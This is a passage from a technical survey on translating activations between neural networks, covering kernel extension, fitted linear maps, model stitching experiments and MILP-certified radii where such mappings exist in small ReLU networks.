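$$\psi_k(\bar x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\sum_j P(\bar x, x_j)\,\psi_k(x_j).$$

*Generative Learning of Densities on Manifolds* (2025) places new points by computing their distances to every existing point and applying the same kernel and normalisation, so the amount of computation grows with the sample size. *Diffusion Nets* (2015) instead trains a neural network to produce the coordinates, which removes the need to keep the original data.

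Dividing by $\lambda_k$ is risky because the eigenvalues approach zero. If $\lambda_k$ is one millionth, the formula multiplies any error in the sum by a million. Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Geometric harmonics*, therefore keep only eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is at least a fraction $\delta$ of the largest, which limits the amplification to $1/\delta$. Their method writes a function as a combination of these eigenvectors and extends each one with the kernel. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) points out that dropping the other eigenvectors smooths the function, so the result does not match the original values exactly, even on the sample.

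Coifman and Lafon also proved a limit on how far a function can be extended. If it oscillates across the data with a frequency of at most $\nu$, it extends to a distance of order $1/\nu$ from the sample. For a segment of length $L$, the first diffusion coordinate extends to a distance comparable to $L$, but the tenth extends only about a tenth as far. A mapping that relies on many coordinates therefore loses fine detail first as its inputs move away from the sample.

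The choice of bandwidth makes this worse. *Multi-Sensor Fusion via Reduction of Dimensionality* (2012) explains that with a Gaussian kernel, the extension reaches a distance proportional to the kernel's width. An accurate embedding needs a narrow kernel, while a far-reaching extension needs a wide one. Using separate kernels for the two steps avoids the conflict, but the second kernel's width then needs justifying too.

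Even within this distance, the extended value need not be right. Of the many functions that agree on the sample, Coifman and Lafon choose the one most concentrated there, a sensible default that has nothing to do with what network B does on the new input. Far away, the answer depends almost entirely on the interpolation method:

| Method | Result far from the sample |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Stays at the value of the nearest sampled point |
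| Nyström extension with the normalised kernel | Settles near the nearest point's coordinate, divided by $\lambda_k$ |
| Geometric harmonics with a Gaussian kernel | Goes to zero |
| Thin-plate splines, used by Stroescu | Continues almost linearly |

It is unsafe for a new point's coordinates to go to zero, because zero lies in the middle of the data. Every nonconstant diffusion coordinate averages to zero over the sample, apart from a weighting for density. If the horse mapping used geometric harmonics to place new points, it would translate a sufficiently unfamiliar picture into the activations for a horse halfway through the training range. The second network would then draw a clear picture of a horse at the wrong angle. Nearest-neighbour interpolation has a similar flaw, since it can only return activations that network B has already produced on the sample. In both cases the translated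 activations look normal, so checking them for unusual values would not reveal the error.

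## Fitting linear mappings and stitching layers

The intrinsic-coordinate method needs densely sampled inputs that vary in only a few ways, which rules out most work with photographs and text. For large networks, researchers usually fit one matrix to paired activations, or train a small layer that joins part of one network to part of another. Both approaches take little compute and produce an output for any input, even one unlike the training data.

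### Orthogonal, linear and affine maps

Run networks A and B on the same $n$ inputs, and write $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$ for their representations of input $i$. The usual fit of an affine map $h \mapsto Mh + c$ minimises the squared error:

$$\min_{M,\,c}\ \sum_i \|M h_i^A + c - h_i^B\|^2.$$

A linear map leaves out $c$. An orthogonal map also restricts $M$ to rotations and reflections, usually after centring both sets of activations and sometimes with a single scale factor. Solving the Procrustes problem gives this map.

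The orthogonal map assumes that the relative distances between inputs are the same in both networks. The affine map only assumes that each of B's activations is a weighted sum of A's plus a constant, so it can also stretch some directions and discard others. A good fit is therefore easier to get but less informative. If A has 1,000 neurons, an affine map can generally fit 1,001 inputs perfectly even if B's activations are random numbers. Only inputs left out of the fit can show whether the map captures a real relationship between the networks.

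The fit is also much more reliable in some directions than in others. Suppose A's activations have standard deviation $s$ along one of their principal directions, and the mapping's typical error is $\sigma$. Least squares estimates the coefficient for that direction with a standard error of about $\sigma/(s\sqrt{n})$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $n = 1{,}000$ inputs, the standard error is about 0.003 for a direction with $s = 1$ but 0.3 for one with $s = 0.01$. An unfamiliar input with an activation of 1 in the second direction gets an error of about 0.3, three times the typical error, even if the true relation is exactly linear.

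If the fitting set doesn't vary in some direction, the data don't determine that direction's coefficient. The standard least-squares solution, which uses the pseudoinverse, sets the coefficient to zero, so a new input's variation in that direction has no effect on the output. An orthogonal map between layers of equal size instead preserves the length of that variation but maps it to an arbitrary output direction. The mapping fitted on movie reviews probably failed to carry over a toxicity probe because the reviews didn't vary in some of the directions the probe uses.

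### Extrapolation with too little and too much freedom

Adding more inputs of the same kind fixes a badly estimated coefficient but not the wrong formula. In the earlier example, the best straight line for B's feature $-(x-0.25)^2$ on inputs from $-1$ to $0$ has an error of $x^2 + x + \tfrac16$. The size of this error is typically about 0.07 on the fitting interval, but it reaches 0.48 at $x = 0.25$, 0.92 at $x = 0.5$ and 2.17 at $x = 1$.

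A more flexible formula can do almost as badly. Suppose B's feature also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, standing for anything in B that A doesn't determine. Fitting polynomials to 1,000 evenly spread inputs then gives these typical distances from the noise-free value:

| Fitted mapping | Error between $-1$ and $0$ | Error at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.07 | 2.2 |
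| Quadratic | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 0.0008 | 1.8 |

The fifth-degree polynomial can represent the true relation exactly, but the noise gives its higher-degree terms small nonzero coefficients, and those terms grow quickly outside the fitting interval. The polynomial and the quadratic would be hard to tell apart on new inputs from inside the interval, because both predict B's noisy feature to within about 0.01 there.

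### Relative representations

*Relative representations* avoid fitting a matrix. The researcher chooses a set of shared inputs $a_1, \dots, a_m$, called anchors, and describes every other input by how similar its representation is to each anchor's:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(f(x), f(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(f(x), f(a_m))\big).$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two representations. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a network's activations does not change these angles, so two networks that differ only in those ways give the same $r(x)$. Later layers trained on $r(x)$ from one network can then take $r(x)$ from the other as input.

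*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* reports a test on autoencoders, with five training runs for each combination of model and dataset. The encoder from one run was joined to the decoder from another with no further training. Reconstruction error was 5 to 35 times lower with relative representations than with ordinary activations. With ordinary activations, mismatched pairs from variational autoencoders, whose training regularises the bottleneck activations, produced meaningful but wrong pictures, so the failures could look convincing.

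The method assumes that both networks preserve angles. Suppose an input has the representation $(1, 1)$ and an anchor has $(1, 0)$, so their cosine is 0.71. If another network triples the first activation, the two become $(3, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$, and the cosine rises to 0.95.

Far from the anchors, the description can also be the same for inputs that the network represents differently. Cosines ignore length, so $h$ and $10h$ have the same description. In a ReLU network whose activations grow steadily along a ray, $r(x)$ approaches a constant even though the activations keep changing. Two representations can also share a description if they differ only in a direction that no anchor uses. With anchors at $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the representations $(3,0,4)$ and $(3,0,-4)$ both have cosines $(0.6, 0)$. An anchor with a nonzero third component would separate them, but no choice of anchors can recover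 length.

### Stitching and its two training rules

A small mapping error doesn't guarantee that network B can use the translated activations. Stitching tests this by letting B finish the computation. The first $i$ layers of A process the input, a stitching layer $T$ translates the result, and the layers of B after layer $j$ produce the output:

$$B_{>j}\big(T(A_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Training updates only $T$ and leaves both networks frozen. $T$ is usually an affine map, and the same map applies at every position in a convolutional image network or every token in a transformer.

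*Direct matching* trains $T$ to reproduce the activations that B would have had on the same input:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\|T(A_{\le i}(x)) - B_{\le j}(x)\|.$$

This needs no labels, and for an affine $T$ it is an ordinary linear fit. *Task-loss matching* trains $T$ to make the final answer correct:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathcal{L}\big(B_{>j}(T(A_{\le i}(x))),\ y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the task's loss. B's normal activations don't appear anywhere in this objective. *NinaXander* (2026), a study of joining frozen recurrent networks to transformers, likewise measures the agreement between two representations separately from how well one allows recovery of the other.

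Training a stitching layer to match B's activations and training it on task loss can give different results. Suppose B's last layer reads one activation $h$ and gives the probability of "cat" as $1/(1+e^{-h})$. On real pictures, $h$ is about 2 for cats and $-2$ for dogs. A stitching layer that sends every cat to 2 reproduces B's usual activation for cats and has a loss of 0.127 per cat. One that sends every cat to 10 has a loss of 0.00005, so task-loss training moves the layer towards 10, although B never produces that activation on any picture.

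### Activations that B never produces

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found this in real image classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, each from a different seed, and stitched every pair of blocks within and between networks of the same type. They initialized each stitching layer by direct matching on 100 images, then trained it on the task loss for 30 passes through the data.

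They ran two basic checks. Within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. Between two networks that differ only in seed, the most similar layer should be the one at the same depth. The table gives the percentage of layers identified correctly with each measure. For direct matching, similarity can be measured by the stitched network's accuracy or by the remaining distance between the activations.

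| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Random guess | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Failing the first check is serious, because stitching a layer to itself only requires leaving its activations unchanged. The starting point passed that check, so the task-loss training must have caused the failure. The second check is hard for every measure on transformers, and the accuracy version of direct matching does barely better on it than task-loss matching.

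To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each layer of B to distinguish the layer's activations on CIFAR-10 pictures from its activations on unrelated images. They then tested whether the detector could distinguish translated activations from B's own. After task-loss matching, it often separated the two almost perfectly, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some layers stitched to themselves ended up with unfamiliar activations even though $T$ had started as the identity. With direct matching, accuracy was high when the detector classified the translated activations as normal and low when it classified them as abnormal.

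After task-loss matching, B's later layers may already be receiving activations outside their normal range, even on familiar images. If the stitched network then fails on unfamiliar images, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the cause is the mapping or the way B's later layers handle unusual activations.

Balogh and Jelasity also used Ding and colleagues' method for testing similarity scores against behaviour. They compared direct matching, scored by accuracy, with how well simple probes performed on each representation. The rank correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across three datasets and both architectures. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers tested on ordinary images.

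### Stitching networks that share no information

Task-loss stitching can succeed even when the two networks have learned unrelated things. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own background colour, so either cue gave the answer. One ResNet-18 had learned to recognise digits regardless of colour, and another had trained only on patches of colour. The digit network scored 97.8% on the coloured digits by itself, and 99.9% when the colour network supplied the earliest layers.

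Some information about shape might have passed through the colour network, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They fed plain patches of colour through the colour network, then through a stitching layer into a network trained on grey digits. They trained the stitching layer to turn each colour into one of the digit labels. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer they tried, while the digit network scored 99.0% on real digits.

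They then used larger networks, all ResNet-50. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and Stylized ImageNet is a version where local texture no longer indicates the class, so a network must rely on shape. The birdsong network classifies ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound.

| Front part | Receiving part | Accuracy, earliest join | Accuracy, join before the final layer | Receiver alone |
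|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten classes | Birdsong | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |

The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the second row, where it gives the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the birdsong row, the inputs are photographs, and the birdsong network's ten outputs stand for ten kinds of object. Without the ImageNet network in front, the birdsong network classifies 6.6% of those photographs correctly.

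The researchers made the noise in the last row without a network, by drawing a random vector for each of the 1,000 classes and adding small random changes to it to create examples. Joining the noise before the third residual block already gave 96.6%.

Smith and colleagues think that stitching works in these cases because the front part's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters are based on. Geometry supports this for joins near the output. An affine map can send ten points in general position in nine or more dimensions to any ten targets, so the stitching layer only has to move each cluster to a place that B classifies correctly. In a smaller network, spreading the noise clusters out lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0%. Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit classifier to itself and, at the later layers, successfully trained the stitching layer to shift every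 answer by one, so that a 7 came out as an 8.

Most of these experiments train the stitching layer on a task that B never learned, which is not how researchers normally use stitching. They still show that a successful stitch isn't enough to prove a shared representation, and the first experiment with coloured digits shows this in the usual setting. The experiments don't show that two networks trained on the same photographs have nothing in common.

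The colour patches also produced 100% accuracy when they passed through an untrained network. Random layers leave different colours easy to separate, and the stitching layer learns the rest of the task. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much unwanted learning the stitching layer does.

Direct matching avoids the same problem only if the paired activations come from matching inputs. Smith and colleagues took an encoder trained on pictures of clothing and a decoder trained on digits, and paired their activations to make the total distance within pairs as small as possible. The joined network turned pictures of clothes into plausible digits. Because the activations were paired by distance rather than by matching inputs, even a close match did not show that the two networks had anything in common.

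### Matching later layers and testing for collisions

Functional latent alignment, which Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg first presented in 2025, is a compromise between the two training rules. It compares B's activations with their normal values at the join and at each later layer up to the last one before the output. If $h_l$ is B's normal activation at layer $l$ and $\tilde h_l$ is the activation in the stitched network, the loss for one input is

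$$\frac{1}{k-j}\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} \frac{\|\tilde h_l - h_l\|}{\|h_l\|},$$

where $k$ is the number of layers in B. This penalises small errors at the join that B's later layers amplify, without letting $T$ reach the right answer by an unusual route.

However, it doesn't solve the problem that Smith and colleagues found. In a later version of the work, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with a few added pixels whose colour gave away the class. Without those pixels, the network did only slightly better than chance. They used pictures with the added pixels to stitch it into a network trained on normal pictures. At the deeper layers, similarity was high under every training rule, including direct matching and functional latent alignment.

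Direct matching fails here because the two cues always occur together in the fitting set. Network A's response to a coloured pixel predicts network B's response to a cat, so the mapping can fit closely even though the networks use different cues. Stitching layers also learned pixel cues that were absent from both networks' training data.

Their remedy is to construct collisions, which are different images that A represents almost identically. For each fitting image, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's representation of it nearly matches that of the original. They then fit $T$ on these constructed images, with B's response to each one as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If B also represents each constructed image like its original, fitting on the constructed images makes little difference. Otherwise, $T$ maps A's activations on ordinary images to the wrong activations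 in B. Under this test, the pixel network's similarity score fell quickly to chance, while networks that differed only in random seed kept more of their similarity. Pairs of networks trained to resist adversarial images kept more than other pairs.

This test can give a low score to a mapping that works on every real photograph, because the constructed images may look nothing like photographs, and a wider range of inputs can contain collisions that a narrower one doesn't. This sensitivity is useful for studying breakdown, since the test finds specific inputs on which the mapping fails. The researchers also point out that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check their method against.

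### Foundation models and distant layers

Failure to stitch can also mislead. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching can still provide evidence that two representations are *not* functionally similar, but this only works if training finds a good stitching layer when one exists. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* that training may fail to find one. They used a small nonlinear network as the stitching layer to join DINOv2, a large network trained on images alone, to SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Both have 24 layers, and the task was to classify satellite pictures.

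| Training of the stitching layer | Accuracy, join at layer 2 | Accuracy, join at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| Direct matching, then task loss | 33.1% | 70.3% |
| Matching B's final features, then task loss | 51.7% | 71.8% |

Better training of the same layer doubles the accuracy at layer 2, where the first result suggested that the networks were incompatible. Direct matching alone scored 49.4% there. It made the error at the join very small but left a much larger difference in SigLIP2's final features. Mai and colleagues think that the frozen layers accumulate and amplify the small mismatch. The form of the layer also mattered, since a linear layer scored only 26.1% at layer 2 even with the best training. In the opposite direction, from SigLIP2 to DINOv2, the linear layer scored 50.3%, close to the nonlinear layer's 53.8%.

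The stitched networks also beat simple classifiers trained on either model's own features, which scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2. Most of that improvement is possible without combining two models. When Mai and colleagues put the same trainable layer inside one model at layer 22, DINOv2 reached 69.9% and SigLIP2 68.9%, so stitching the two added only about two points. Across three datasets, the stitched networks still beat both single-model controls in 16 of 18 comparisons, which suggests the models complement each other.

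The fitting set didn't have to match the task. Final-feature matching on 1.1 million general images scored 53.8% on the satellite pictures, compared with 54.7% with satellite pictures in the fitting set. General images did slightly better on a set of animal photographs.

A flexible enough stitching layer can join even very different parts of networks. *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* (Traft, 2026) joins the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of a Swin-Tiny transformer and reports ImageNet accuracy close to that of the original networks. The method uses nonlinear adapters and can join very early layers to very late ones. This is useful for building new networks from old parts, but the adapter may be performing computation that neither network performed at that point.

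### Choices for studying breakdown

Direct matching is the better starting point for finding where a mapping fails, because it gives an error for every input, including unfamiliar ones with no correct label. B's later layers may amplify some errors and suppress others, so the researcher should also run the translated activations through the rest of B and compare the output with B's own output on the same input. Comparing it with the correct label would count B's mistakes as failures of the mapping. If B is only 60% accurate on some unfamiliar pictures, even a perfect mapping would give 60% accuracy.

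A sensible test is to fit an orthogonal map, an affine map and a small nonlinear map to the same pairs, then track each map's error as the inputs become less like the training data. A good fit with the orthogonal map is the strongest evidence of shared structure, because that map is the least flexible of the three. If only the nonlinear map fits well, the result depends more on the choice of formula, and the map's predictions far from the training data are less reliable.

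Several controls are worth running, and each can reveal a different problem:

| Control | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| New inputs of the same kind | Too many parameters for the number of pairs |
| An untrained network in place of A | The stitching layer learns the task itself |
| B stitched to itself | The extra layer and its training explain the gain |
| Inputs that separate two cues, such as digits on the wrong colours | The mapping depends on a coincidence in the fitting set |
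| A whole kind of input left out of the fit | The formula extrapolates wrongly |

The last control can give a warning before the inputs leave the networks' training distribution. In the straight-line example, setting aside random inputs between $-1$ and $0$ gives a typical error of 0.07 on them, the same as on the fitting set. Fitting the line only between $-1$ and $-0.25$ gives a typical error of 0.04 there but 0.22 on the inputs between $-0.25$ and $0$.

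## Computing exactly where a mapping exists in small networks

When inputs vary in only one or two ways, a researcher can determine where a mapping exists without fitting one. The calculation uses only the two networks, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of formula for the mapping. For small ReLU networks, the result can be a proof that covers every input in a region, including unsampled ones.

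### Sweeping outward from the training data

The simplest procedure is to compute the Jacobian $J_A$ of network A, the source of the mapping, on a grid that covers the training data and a wide margin around it. Automatic differentiation gives $J_A$ at each grid point, and the sign of its determinant is then plotted. Where neighbouring points have opposite signs, a fold runs between them. The sign change closest to the training data marks the first place where A stops being locally invertible.

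The determinant exists only if A has as many features as the inputs have independent directions. If A has more, one can instead plot the smallest singular value of $J_A$, which is zero wherever A loses a direction. For $d = 2$, the zeros generally form curves if A has two features and isolated points if it has three. With four or more features there are generally no zeros, only regions of small values where the mapping is unstable. It also helps to plot the size of $J_B J_A^{+}$, because losing a direction doesn't harm the mapping if B doesn't change along it.

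The Brusselator is simple enough to work out by hand. Cui and colleagues use a rule that moves the state $(x, y)$ forward by a time step $\tau$:

$$x' = x + \tau\big(1 + x^2y - (b+1)x\big), \qquad y' = y + \tau\big(bx - x^2y\big),$$

where $b$ is a constant of the reaction. The determinant of this map is

$$1 - \tau(b+1) + 2\tau xy - \tau(1-\tau)x^2.$$

For a time step of $\tau = 0.15$ and $b = 2.1$, the determinant is zero on the curve $y = 0.425x - 1.78/x$, which is the fold. At the reaction's equilibrium, $(1, 2.1)$, the determinant is 1.04. Directly below the equilibrium, the fold is at $y = -1.36$. It would be at $y = -7.98$ with a time step of 0.05 and at $y = 0.23$ with a step of 0.3.

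Cui and colleagues plotted the fold for this rule and for a ReLU network trained to imitate it. In both, shorter time steps moved the fold further away. Increasing $b$ in the rule itself moved the fold and the system's closed loop closer until they touched and then crossed. Once they crossed, the predicted motion was physically meaningless, not just inaccurate. The network's fold was a chain of straight segments because a ReLU network's Jacobian determinant is constant within each linear region and changes only at the borders.

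Sweeps quickly become impractical as the dimension $d$ grows. A grid with 100 points in each direction has 10,000 points for $d = 2$ and $10^{20}$ for $d = 10$. A sweep can also miss a fold narrower than the grid spacing or a collision between distant inputs. *JacNet* (2024) quotes Hadamard's classical result that a nonzero determinant rules out distant collisions if the map is also *proper*, meaning that the inputs mapped into any closed and bounded set themselves form a closed and bounded set. This result applies to maps on the whole space, so it doesn't cover a sweep over a bounded region.

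A stricter derivative test covers a whole box of inputs. For a smooth map $f$ with equally many inputs and outputs, the test uses a matrix whose $i$-th row is the gradient of the $i$-th output, where each row's gradient can be taken at a different point in the box. If the matrix is invertible for every choice of points, $f$ is invertible on the box. If $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$, then by the mean value theorem, each output has a point between the two inputs where its gradient is perpendicular to $x_1 - x_2$. The matrix built from those points sends $x_1 - x_2$ to zero, and since it is invertible, the two inputs must be equal.

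*Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) explains how to check all choices of points at once with Taylor models, which are polynomials with guaranteed error bounds. The test applies to smooth networks, such as those with tanh units. If it fails, the map may still be invertible.

### A radius with a proof

Cui and colleagues' main method searches directly for collisions. It relies on their theorem, stated earlier, that a mapping from A to B exists on a closed and bounded region $S$ exactly when $p^\star = 0$, where $p^\star$ is the largest difference between B's representations of two inputs in $S$ that A represents identically.

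Now let $S$ contain every input within distance $r$ of a chosen input $x_c$. The *certified radius* is the largest $r$ for which $p^\star = 0$.

Take the earlier example, in which A's feature is $x$ and B's is $-(x-0.25)^2$, and centre the region on $x_c = -0.5$. From A to B, the mapping exists at every radius, because two inputs with the same $x$ are the same input. From B to A, two different inputs collide when they add up to 0.5. The right end of the region is $r - 0.5$, and the input that collides with it is $1 - r$, so

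$$p^\star(r) = \max(0,\ 2r - 1.5).$$

The certified radius is therefore 0.75, where the region just reaches the fold at $x = 0.25$. At radius 1, the worst collision is between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.5$, and $p^\star = 0.5$.

In a real network there is no such formula, but bisection finds the radius. It works because enlarging a region can't remove a collision. In the example, the search starts with a range of 0 to 2. Testing radius 1 finds a collision, testing 0.5 and then 0.75 finds none, and the next radius to test is 0.875. Each test halves the remaining range, so after ten tests it is 0.002 wide.

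When only the input $x_c$ matters, the useful distance is from $x_c$ to the nearest input that collides with it. In the example, that input is $x = 1$, at a distance of 1.5. This distance is never smaller than the certified radius. Cui and colleagues computed both for a random ReLU network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of ten units, where the mapping had to recover the input from the output. Around $x = -1$, the certified radius was 0.322, and the nearest input with the same output was 0.553 away. Around $-1.8$ and $-0.3$, the certified radii were 0.157 and 0.214, so the radius can vary about twofold with the choice of centre, even in one small network.

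### Turning ReLU units into constraints

To compute $p^\star$, a solver has to search infinitely many pairs of inputs. ReLU units make this possible because each has only two states, on and off. Let $z$ be a unit's pre-activation, $y$ its output, and $l$ and $u$ known limits with $l \le z \le u$. Add a variable $t$ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Then $y = \max(0, z)$ is equivalent to

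$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le z - l(1-t), \qquad y \le ut, \qquad t \in \{0,1\}.$$

Suppose $l = -2$, $u = 3$ and $z = 1.5$. The solver has to set $t$ to 1, because $t = 0$ would require $y$ to be both at most 0 and at least 1.5. The constraints then leave only $y = 1.5$.

The limits $l$ and $u$ come from passing the whole region through the network layer by layer and tracking the lowest and highest value each unit could take. If both limits have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off in that region. Tighter limits leave fewer units undecided, which makes the search faster.

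The full problem contains two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each passing through both networks. The condition $f_A(x_1) = f_A(x_2)$ is a linear equation in the activations of A's last hidden layer. If we measure differences by their largest coordinate, the objective needs only a few more on–off variables to select that coordinate and its sign. Everything else is linear, so the problem is a *mixed-integer linear program*. Using Euclidean distance instead makes it quadratic.

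Solvers handle such problems by *branch and bound*. The solver first lets every $t$ take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an easy linear problem whose answer is an upper limit on $p^\star$. It then chooses one $t$, solves the problem again with $t = 0$ and with $t = 1$, and continues splitting. It can drop any branch whose upper limit is no higher than the largest difference found so far. Two identical inputs always satisfy the constraints and give a difference of zero, so $p^\star$ is at least zero. If the upper limit falls to zero on every branch, $p^\star$ is exactly zero and the mapping exists throughout the region.

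For two networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, the problem has 256 on–off variables for the units, 64 for each input in each network. These variables have about $10^{77}$ combinations, so the solver must rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

The same constraints also apply to networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. Since $x = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, ReLU units can carry the input forward unchanged, so the residual network is equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network with extra units.

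### Nine pruned copies of one network

Cui and colleagues tested the method on the Van der Pol equation, which describes an oscillator that settles into a repeating cycle:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2 - x_1.$$

Network A takes a state $(x_1, x_2)$ and predicts the state 0.2 time units later. It has two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. The training data were 1,000 trajectories that started at random points with both coordinates between $-3$ and $3$. The researchers compared A with nine pruned versions of it, in which 40%, 50% or 60% of the weights are zero. They certified mappings between outputs in regions around the origin. They measured distance by the larger of the two coordinate differences, so a region of radius $r$ is a square of half-width $r$.

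| Pruned network B | Weights set to zero | Certified radius, A to B | Certified radius, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B_1$ | 40% | 3.0820 | 3.4609 |
| $B_2$ | 40% | 3.0820 | 3.1055 |
| $B_3$ | 40% | 3.0820 | 3.8555 |
| $B_4$ | 50% | 3.0820 | 3.6484 |
| $B_5$ | 50% | 3.0820 | 2.6523 |
| $B_6$ | 50% | 3.0820 | 3.8203 |
| $B_7$ | 60% | 3.0820 | 3.6328 |
| $B_8$ | 60% | 3.0820 | 3.9727 |
| $B_9$ | 60% | 3.0820 | 4.5547 |

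The radius from A to B is always the same because it depends on where A first gives two different inputs the same output, which happens just beyond 3.0820. Up to that radius, every input has a different output, so A's output determines the input and therefore B's output, whatever B is. Just beyond it, the mapping could still exist if B also gave those two inputs the same output, but none of the nine pruned networks did.

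Every radius in the table matches a multiple of $1/256$ to four decimal places, so the bisection probably stopped at a resolution of about 0.004. Differences smaller than that wouldn't show.

From B to A, the radius varies because each pruned network folds in a different place. The radius for $B_5$ is less than 3, so both inputs in its first collision lie inside the square that the training data covered evenly. The mapping from $B_5$ to A therefore fails even on inputs from the region covered in training.

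The exact solution of the equation never brings two different states together, so the fold in $B_5$ is an error of the network. The error isn't surprising, because the true motion shrinks small areas to roughly a fifth of their size near the edges $x_1 = \pm 3$, while it enlarges them slightly at the origin. The correct determinant near those edges is therefore only about 0.2, and a modest error in the network's slopes could make it negative. This may be why so many of the radii are close to the edge of the training square, but the paper doesn't test the explanation.

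More pruning did not clearly make the mapping worse. The average radius from B to A was 3.47 at 40% pruning, 3.37 at 50% and 4.05 at 60%, although three networks at each level are too few to establish a trend. A large radius means only that the network keeps different inputs apart, not that it is accurate.

All of these mappings use outputs, which have only two numbers, for inputs that vary in two ways. Mappings that use hidden layers could have larger radii, as they did in the parabola experiment. The constraints allow representations of any size, but Cui and colleagues left different input and output dimensions for later work.

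### Failures beyond the nearest one

A certified radius gives only the distance to the nearest failure. The square for $B_5$ covers 78% of the training square's area, but the mapping may also work on most of the remaining 22%, because the square stops growing in every direction once it contains one collision.

Dividing the inputs into many small boxes shows in more detail where the mapping exists, but certifying each box separately is not enough, because inputs in one box can collide with inputs in another. A researcher also has to check pairs of boxes, with $x_1$ in one and $x_2$ in the other. For 100 boxes, that makes 5,050 problems, including the 100 single-box checks. Keeping $x_1$ in the training region and searching for $x_2$ outside it takes less computation, and directly tests whether an unfamiliar input collides with a familiar one.

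The certificate also shows only that some mapping exists. It gives no formula for the mapping and no information about how well a particular fitted one works. If the fitted mapping $T$ is affine or a small ReLU network, the same constraints can find its largest error in the region:

$$\max_{x \in S}\ \|T(f_A(x)) - f_B(x)\|.$$

This problem has one input instead of two, so it needs about half as many on–off variables. If a mapping exists throughout $S$ but $T$ has a large error there, the cause is the fitted formula or an instability, not a collision.

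### Collisions within a tolerance

Exact equality is the wrong requirement when activations contain any error. Two inputs whose representations in A differ by one part in a billion don't count as a collision, even if B represents them very differently. In large models, exact collisions may almost never occur. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that language models almost surely give different prompts different representations. An exact test on such a model would show that a mapping exists from its representations to any function of the prompt, however unstable that mapping is.

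A tolerance $\delta$ fixes this. Replace $p^\star$ with

$$p^\star(\delta) = \max_{x_1, x_2 \in S} \|f_B(x_1) - f_B(x_2)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|f_A(x_1) - f_A(x_2)\| \le \delta.$$

The problem remains a mixed-integer linear program if we measure both differences by their largest coordinate. The optimal value $p^\star(\delta)$ also limits how accurate any mapping can be. If the measured activation lies halfway between the worst pair's representations in A, it is within $\delta/2$ of both, and the mapping's output is wrong by at least $p^\star(\delta)/2$ for one of them.

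In the example around $x_c = -0.5$, the exact certified radius from B to A was 0.75. At that radius, $p^\star(\delta) = \sqrt{\delta}$, so a tolerance of 0.01 in B's feature allows inputs to differ by up to 0.1. At radius 0.5, the same tolerance allows a difference of up to 0.019. If we require the difference to be at most 0.05, the acceptable radius is 0.675. This excludes the inputs nearest the fold, where the mapping is too unstable to use.

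### How the cost grows

The number of inputs may limit the method more than the number of units does. When Cui and colleagues timed the solver on random single-layer residual networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per run, the running time increased more with the number of inputs than with the number of hidden units. They had built these networks to be invertible, so the solver could never stop early by finding a collision.

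*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) studies the simplest version of the problem, which is whether a single ReLU layer gives every input a different output. It does exactly when, for every possible pattern of active units, the weights of those units span all $d$ input dimensions. Checking this is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Under a standard assumption, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the layer. But the paper also gives an algorithm whose exponential factor, $(d+1)^d$, depends only on the input dimension. That factor is 9 for two dimensions and about 26 billion for ten.

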